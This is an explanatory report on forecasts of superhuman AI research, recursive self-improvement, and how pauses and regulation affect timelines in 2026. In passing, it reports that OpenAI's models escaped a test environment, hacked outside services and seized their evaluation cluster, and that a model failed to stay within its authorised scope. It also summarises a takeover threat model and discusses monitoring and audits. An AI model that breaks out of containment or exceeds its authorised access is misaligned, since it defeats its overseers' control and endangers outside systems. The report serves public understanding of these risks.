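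Mowshowitz thinks that the November shift towards shorter timelines was in the right direction, but that much of it should have happened months earlier. He also worries that some people are now overreacting. He points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date of a milestone. The team's dates could therefore become much later if METR revises its estimate downwards.

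The AI Futures Project told a reader that a year of evidence should reduce forecast uncertainty on average, but could increase it if AC came to look further away. The remaining probability would then spread over later years, when compute and staff grow more slowly and each step takes longer. The November forecasts can still be tested early. If the leading companies still clearly need human researchers in late 2027, that will be strong evidence against the February median, and there will be little time left for the simpler estimates to prove correct.

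## Which timelines depend on the feedback, and where do forecasters disagree?

Some forecasts of advanced AI would barely change if AI gave its developers no further help, but Dwarkesh Patel's would change by years. Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, thinks AI may match the best humans at AI research within about two years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) predicts that such AI would then produce as much progress in one year as there was in the roughly six years between OpenAI's releases of GPT-3 and GPT-6.

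If AI reaches that level at the end of 2028, the next six years' worth of progress would be complete by the end of 2029. The same progress would take until the end of 2034 at the old pace, or until the end of 2031 at twice that pace, which is roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic. So unless AI masters research sooner, Patel's forecast requires much stronger feedback than anyone has measured.

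### Dates for automated AI research

Forecasts that stop at automated AI research depend less on the feedback. In May 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% or higher chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. The Decoder reported that he put the chance of this happening by 2027 at about 30%. He explained in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that a person could tell such a system to make a better version of itself, and it would do the rest alone. His forecast extended a trend that he thought would, if anything, speed up. Clark heads Anthropic's new research institute, which Axios considers partly a "positioning play" for a company that has built its brand on responsibility.

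OpenAI's *Research acceleration* sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. A company may choose a target that it has only a modest chance of meeting, so the date isn't a probability estimate. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki are both co-authors of that paper, so its date, Clark's and OpenAI's aren't independent.

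All three are close to what a simple trend would give. OpenAI says its automated research intern can do tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Suppose that means three working days, and that a months-long project takes 60. The length of task AI can do then has to grow 20-fold, or double a little over four times. If it doubles every four months, AI can do months-long projects by early 2028. If it doubles every seven months, that happens in about March 2029.

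This is only an illustration, not Chan and colleagues' own calculation. Its starting point may also be too high, because people had to help OpenAI's agents with over half of the successful tasks lasting only four to eight hours. The four-month doubling time probably already reflects some help from AI, but these dates don't depend on that help increasing.

### What changed Christiano's and Patel's minds

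Paul Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made ChatGPT possible. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself about timelines. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Patel called Christiano's timelines "relatively modest", with a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Patel didn't name the milestone in his summary, so it is hard to say exactly how much Christiano's timelines have changed.

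In November 2026 Christiano saw "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if companies don't slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him on two developments of the previous two months that changed his mind, which were how well AI systems were doing on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and the reporting from Anthropic and METR on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. Christiano stressed that the pace had roughly doubled even after accounting for diminishing returns and scarce compute. This is good evidence against the view that those obstacles would cancel out AI's help from the start, but weaker evidence about the next doubling, since the obstacles could still grow.

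Christiano also gave three public lectures that month. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published them in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, along with his claim that there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals, deciding what happens on Earth and being too powerful for people to stop. He says any number is a subjective opinion, because he has no quantitative model or comparable past events to work from. He thinks much of the risk lies beyond the first year. According to Mother Jones, his warning that AI might overthrow a government within six months is an outlier, and most people in AI safety still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

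Patel (2025) changed his mind more recently and more sharply, describing himself in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* as "moderately bearish in the short term". He was puzzled that some people who expected human-like AI soon also welcomed the growing use of training on tasks with checkable answers. Companies were paying other firms to build practice tasks that taught models to use a web browser or Excel, which seemed pointless to him if AI would soon learn such things on the job as people do.

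Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he thought AI that matches the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away". He now expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

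Progress in mathematics was an important reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Patel says the solution took 88 hours. He still thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything, and complains that GPT-6 can't edit his videos. But he no longer thinks AI has to learn like a human before it can automate AI research. He expects automated research to come first and the missing abilities to follow.

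Mowshowitz made only minor updates in November because he had already expected the acceleration. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. He thinks plans should allow for the real possibility of superintelligence in 2027.

### Later dates and doubts

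The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. It defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it had. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

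The institute surveyed its experts in April and May 2026, before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and METR's report. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

In late July 2026, forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, which asked more directly about acceleration, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Those odds now look low beside METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, although that estimate covers only one company.

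In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. AGI here means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He bases the forecast mainly on extrapolating existing trends such as METR's time horizons. He lists RSI as a reason why AGI might come earlier, but calls it one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. Nobody knows what happens when a company has far more AI talent than compute, and he thinks the feedback could fizzle out or "go vertical".

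Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls large language models (LLMs) "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denied in September that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*.

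Other sceptics responded to the November updates. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) describes writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then becoming less comfortable with that position within weeks. Naam argued on 21 November that OpenAI's and Google's data on real work contradict the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Salvaggio treats the intelligence explosion and RSI as speculative, and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

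### The positions compared

In the table, "unknown" means that the forecaster or survey gave no clear answer. "High" means that the date depends on AI speeding up its own development much more than it already has.

| Who | Stated | Milestone | Date or probability | Reliance on feedback inside AI companies | Reliance on adoption outside them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI fully trains its own successor | At least 60% by end of 2028 | Moderate; he expects the trend to speed up | Unknown |
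| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chan and colleagues | 2026 | AI automates months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 (tentative) | Low; extends recent trends | Unknown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | High | Low |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a third within a year | High | Unknown |
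| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | High | Unknown |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 | High for the step from SAR to superintelligence | Unknown |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 | Low; feedback could make it earlier | None; he forecasts adoption separately |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Unknown | Unknown |
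| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | Unknown | Unknown |
| METR's pilot | 2025 | Threefold acceleration by 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | The milestone is itself an acceleration | Unknown |
| Tadepalli | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Not likely in 2027 | Doubts that feedback would be enough | May need data from other fields |
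| Toby Ord | 2026 | Slower AI progress | From 2027 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Yann LeCun | September 2026 | Human-level intelligence | Unknown; not with LLMs | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gary Marcus | September 2026 | AGI | Unknown; not yet reached | Unknown | Unknown |

The early dates are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because the forecasters influence one another. Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his essay. Mother Jones mentions Christiano's marriage to Ajeya Cotra of METR as a sign of how small the field is. Christiano, Patel and the AI Futures Project were also responding to the same METR report, and none of them cites the evidence that Anthropic removed from it. If METR later lowers its estimate, their dates should move together.

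### How much of the gap comes from definitions

The AI Futures Project expects SAR in 2027, while Alexander, who wrote *AI 2027* with several of the project's forecasters, has a median of 2034 for AGI. These forecasts are for different milestones. An SAR only has to do AI research, whereas Alexander's AGI has to be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

A fairer comparison uses the AI Futures Project's later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance before 2028. Alexander gives AGI, as he defines it, a 25% chance by 2027. That milestone is easier to reach than TED-AI, so his chance for TED-AI by then should be at most 25%.

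The seven-year gap is now a gap between probabilities of 25% or less and 35–65%. Much of the apparent disagreement came from comparing different milestones and reducing each forecast to one year. At least ten percentage points of real disagreement remain, though some of that could be due to timing if Alexander wrote before METR's report came out. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project also disagree about SAR, and timing can't explain that because they forecast the same milestone in the same month and had read the same report.

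Definitions can also make a disagreement look smaller than it is. Patel forecasts when AI will match the best expert in every field, while the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast only requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional. Patel expects the harder milestone about 20 years earlier, so the gap would be wider if both used the same definition. Definitions also matter on Metaculus, where about the same number of people answered each of two questions, but the forecasts are four years apart.

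### How strong the feedback is

Even people who follow AI closely have misjudged how much AI speeds up AI progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, but METR's November estimate implies about 1.7 if AI caused 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic.

Tadepalli doubts that AI caused so much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but he thinks growth in compute for experiments is a likely one. If AI caused only 40% of a twofold acceleration, the pace without AI would have been 1.6 times the old one, AI's contribution would be a factor of just 1.25, and Greenblatt would have been right. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its compute for experiments grew.

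Dean Ball makes a similar-sounding point in Hyperdimensional but draws a different conclusion. He observes that leading AI companies have enormously increased the compute they use to run models since METR's baseline period. Much of that compute runs the agents that help with research, so it is part of AI's contribution and doesn't compete with it. Ball adds that this contribution costs money. He describes weak recursion, in which AI is a key input to better AI, as "bounded by the capital its builders can marshal".

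OpenAI's own figures, which Patel cites as evidence of acceleration, support Ball. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents per person a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. At $7,000 per working day, one researcher uses about $1.75 million worth a year. Two more sevenfold rises would bring that to about $86 million. Growth like this can't last long unless agents become much cheaper or labs get much more money. Forecasters who don't mention adoption may still be relying on it to provide that money.

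Ball's terms also help explain why people react differently to the same report. He expects that weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the coming year than it ever has. Readers who hear that "RSI has started" may assume the strong kind, in which AI develops its successor by itself, and conclude that superintelligence is about a year away. Weak recursion could become strong as AI takes over more of the planning, but Ball's distinction doesn't include an estimate of how long that would take. Naam's estimate that the feedback needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself is a more specific reason to expect a long wait.

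### Whether current methods are enough

LeCun, Marcus and Patel disagree less about today's models than their conclusions suggest. Patel calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, so he would agree with Marcus that it isn't AGI. He could even accept LeCun's view of LLMs, as long as LLMs were good enough at research to find whatever replaces them.

Patel thinks they will be, because AI research has measurable goals. Ord recently wrote that AI is starting to automate mathematical proof, but there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that they matter less in AI research. Mathematicians value a new concept more than another proof, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model or uses less compute. Trying thousands of combinations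 of existing ideas could therefore be very valuable to them.

His main example is the transformer, the model design behind modern LLMs, which Google researchers published in 2017. Others had already identified attention, its central ingredient, as a way to train on longer sequences in parallel. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. That may be true, but the right combination is easy to recognise in hindsight. In 2015 researchers had many other combinations to try, most of them useless, and each test would have taken compute.

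Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that defining a good measure is most of the work, because a company has to turn a vague goal such as "good judgement" into something a model can practise without learning to cheat. Patel answers that some measures of general ability don't depend on any particular approach, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that earlier methods spread well beyond the tasks they were designed for. The transformer began as a translation system, and companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding.

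He also commissioned a study of progress in pre-training between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did, and most of the gains in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This supports his view of pre-training but provides little evidence about the later stage, in which models practise particular kinds of work. Patel's own essay of December 2025 described how much outside help companies were buying for that stage.

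Tadepalli makes this objection more generally. He argues that METR's report, which concerns AI's contribution to AI research, provides no evidence on whether a superhuman AI researcher could quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. People who expect long timelines often doubt that step, because progress in other fields may depend on data that AI companies can't generate on their own computers. Tadepalli finds this plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm side.

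Researchers should be able to test this before anyone builds superintelligence. If AI-run research also produced models that were much better at video editing or managing a project, without new practice tasks from people in those jobs, Patel's view would look much stronger. If every new skill still needed its own data, SAR could arrive in 2027 and TED-AI many years later.

### Capabilities or effects in the world

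Alexander, unusually, forecasts what AI can do separately from what organisations do with it. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. For comparison, he estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. Adding his median for the gap to his median for the capability puts AI doing half of these jobs around 2044, although medians don't strictly add up this way.

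The same person can therefore expect AGI in 2034 and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will take decades to transform most work. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. His question is a fair challenge to forecasts of economic change, but it doesn't count against Clark's forecast, which a single company could fulfil without anyone outside noticing. Clark told Axios that today's institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates, so he expects their slowness to hold back the benefits.

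A fast takeoff in capabilities could also shorten the delay between AI gaining a capability and organisations using it. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI might become superintelligent at organising its own adoption, and then even slow hospitals and ministries could change quickly. But regulation could hold adoption back if AI isn't clever enough to get around it.

Christiano's takeover forecast concerns an effect in the world, but a takeover wouldn't need an institutional takeoff. AI systems that seized control of an AI company's computers wouldn't have to wait for other organisations to redesign their work. OpenAI's agents seized computers on a small scale in July 2026, when they took over the cluster running their evaluation. AI systems attempting a takeover would still have to overcome people trying to stop them, so a forecast of superintelligence within a year doesn't necessarily imply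 takeover within a year.

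## How do pauses, rules and public resistance affect the forecasts?

The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 describe what could happen if nobody deliberately slows down. But OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the second half of 2026, and Dario Amodei has asked Congress for a legal limit on the pace of AI development. Those pauses were probably too short to delay the forecast dates by more than a few weeks. A longer pause could delay them much more, depending on who took part and what work they continued.

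### What the forecasts assume

Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that AI companies won't slow down, but they hope this assumption proves wrong. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align an SAR (make it reliably do what people intend). Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year also assumes that companies don't slow down. Mowshowitz writes that timelines will lengthen if AI companies or governments act together to limit the pace of AI development.

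Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute ask when a milestone will actually arrive, so careful forecasters have to allow for pauses and new laws as well as technical progress. This could explain part of the gap between their dates and the AI Futures Project's, although their definitions also differ.

To turn a full-speed forecast into a prediction, a reader has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 at full speed, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it into a later year. The overall chance of SAR in 2027 is then 42% (0.6 × 0.7), which is below even odds. It could be lower still, because companies and governments have the most reason to slow AI down when it is advancing quickly. If the chance of such a slowdown were 40% in the cases where SAR would otherwise arrive in 2027, the overall chance would be 36% (0.6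 × 0.6).

Even "full speed" forecasts can include some interruptions. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers a period in which the company suspended some of its training, so forecasters who extend that trend assume that interruptions of this size will continue.

### The pauses of 2026

Two incidents prompted OpenAI's pauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July the company's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet.

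| What stopped | Company | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | OpenAI | Two weeks in the summer |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | Still on hold on 18 August; restarted on 28 August |
| Higher-risk training environments | Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
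| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Pretraining of the next frontier model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Anthropic | No end date as of 30 November |

OpenAI reported the restart on 28 August in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

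OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models had resumed.

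OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, so even if all training had stopped, the company would have lost less than a month. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the summer pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) nonetheless describes "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Some of that loss will outlast the pauses. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models much more closely, which increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%. If a company's chips grow 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues give for the world's total stock, a 20% overhead uses up just under two months of growth. The loss applies only to monitored work and lasts as long as the monitoring does.

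GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released only about a month after the planned date. Mowshowitz mentions the release almost in passing in *AI #196*, in a week full of other news.

Anthropic's delay is different because no incident caused it. The company wants time to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. These moves could slow its other research even after January.

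Data centre developers also cancelled projects in 2026, some of them after local opposition. A cancelled site doesn't stop anyone's research, and the chips may go somewhere else. If the world's stock of AI chips was a tenth smaller than planned but still grew 3.3-fold a year, it would reach the planned size about a month late. Persistent opposition would matter more. If it cut growth to 2.5-fold a year, the stock would reach the size planned for three years ahead about 11 months late.

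### How much a three-month pause would delay a milestone

Suppose the leading company is 12 months from a milestone and progress is steady. If every company stops for three months and then carries on as before, the milestone arrives after 15 months. The delay would still be three months if AI were speeding up research, because each company would resume from where it stopped.

It is rarely that simple. The next table changes one thing at a time.

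| During the three months | First company reaches the milestone after | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stops everywhere, including deliveries of chips | 15 months | 3 months |
| Research stops everywhere, but new chips keep arriving | 13.3 months | 1.3 months |
| Only the leader stops, and a rival two months behind continues | 14 months | 2 months |
| The leader stops releasing models but uses them internally | 12 months | None at first |

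The delay is shorter if chips keep arriving during the pause, because companies restart with more computing power. The second row assumes that algorithmic efficiency normally grows threefold a year and training compute fourfold, as in the earlier example of how the two combine. Three months of deliveries would then multiply compute by about 1.4, which would make up for more than half of the progress lost to the pause. Companies might not be able to use all the new chips immediately, so the true delay would be between 1.3 and three months.

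A company can also keep improving its algorithms while it postpones a large training run. At the same growth rates, a run that starts six weeks late could have about a third more effective compute than if it had started on time. Anthropic's next model may therefore arrive later but be more capable. The delay would then improve safety only if the extra security and alignment work is also enough to manage the risks from the added capability.

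If rivals continue, a pause delays the milestone only until one of them reaches it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans, reports his view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also notes that Google has released four frontier models since mid-October. A rival that relies on copying the leader's methods or training on the leader's outputs may slow down too, but nobody knows by how much.

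Stopping releases does the least to slow capabilities, since the lost revenue affects the company's research only later. Outsiders see no new models and may wrongly conclude that progress has slowed. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing, and that current reporting laws either don't properly cover internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report.

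### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait that exempts safety research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control.

The effect depends on how many models a company needs. In the earlier example, a company needs four new models to get from automated coding to an SAR and finishes one every two months.

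| Wait after each model | Time for the whole step |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| 14 days | About 10 months |
| 60 days | About 16 months |
| 90 days | About 20 months |

These are upper estimates, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. The company might also improve its software in ways that don't need a new model, or wait less often by making each new model a bigger improvement.

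Still, a fixed wait has an advantage over a single pause because it slows progress most when progress would otherwise be fastest. If each model takes two months, a 90-day wait makes each round two and a half times as long. If rounds had shrunk to two weeks, the wait would make them more than seven times as long. A single three-month pause would delay both companies by three months, after which they would accelerate as before.

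Any limit on the pace of AI progress also requires a way to measure that pace. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published figures on the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using them for this purpose. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it should fall as pretraining improves. But it would leave out much of the gains from later training, including the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused.

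### The case for more time

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues instead that companies have to slow down enough to get through a dangerous stretch safely. Besides the waiting period, he proposes compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Regulators could also block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had outgrown its safeguards.

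An open letter from some AI company employees has added to the pressure for slower development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that people in the industry continue to warn that their newest models may become too powerful to control.

More time helps most where dangers can spread faster than defences. Chan and colleagues give biology as an example. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, so extra months might matter less.

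Chan and colleagues make three groups of proposals, most of which don't require anyone to slow down immediately. To give governments *visibility*, companies would report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI agents. Inspectors could work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants.

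For *steering*, governments could limit how much AI capabilities rise within a given period and work with data centre operators on how to pause particular research workloads. They would also need ways to check that companies and other countries were keeping to an agreement. *Preparation* covers emergency plans, defences against misuse, and better tools for officials and citizens. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion, because they expect progress during one to outpace normal policymaking.

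OpenAI's experience supports the case for outside checks. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the repairs. A company that decides for itself when a pause has achieved enough has a commercial reason to end it early.

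### The case against slowing down

The most common objection to a pause is competition. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China kept going at its current pace, a pause of "a year or two" in America alone would erase that lead. Chinese companies would then reach the milestone first, and the pause would delay it by a year at most.

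Amodei proposes slowing China as well. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop remote use of data centres from there, and protect model weights and research secrets. He also wants the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. Doing both is hard, because a government losing access to chips may see less reason to accept limits on how it uses the ones it has.

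Companies make a milder version of the same argument. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke in August of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". If other companies will soon have equally dangerous models, a company that stops may lose the chance to build defences against them, but this is also a reason for an agreement that covers everyone.

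The Trump administration has refused to slow AI. Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" it, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026), and he has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. His administration has backed voluntary commitments by AI companies and a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but neither limits the pace of AI development. Terry writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

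Some critics worry more about regulators than about AI itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei would give officials power over AI without explaining who controls them, and that large companies can afford to comply with rules that shut out smaller ones. Chan and colleagues share part of this concern, and warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

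Others think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. If it passed and other countries followed, forecasts for superintelligence would depend mainly on how well governments could enforce the ban, rather than on the pace of research. None of the models of AI progress includes an estimate of enforcement.

Slowing AI progress would also delay its benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, so people who are ill now could die during a long pause. Where something other than AI limits progress, benefits would be delayed by less than the length of the pause. For example, if trials and approval take five years, a three-month delay in AI would still delay a drug that AI had yet to discover, but not one already being tested.
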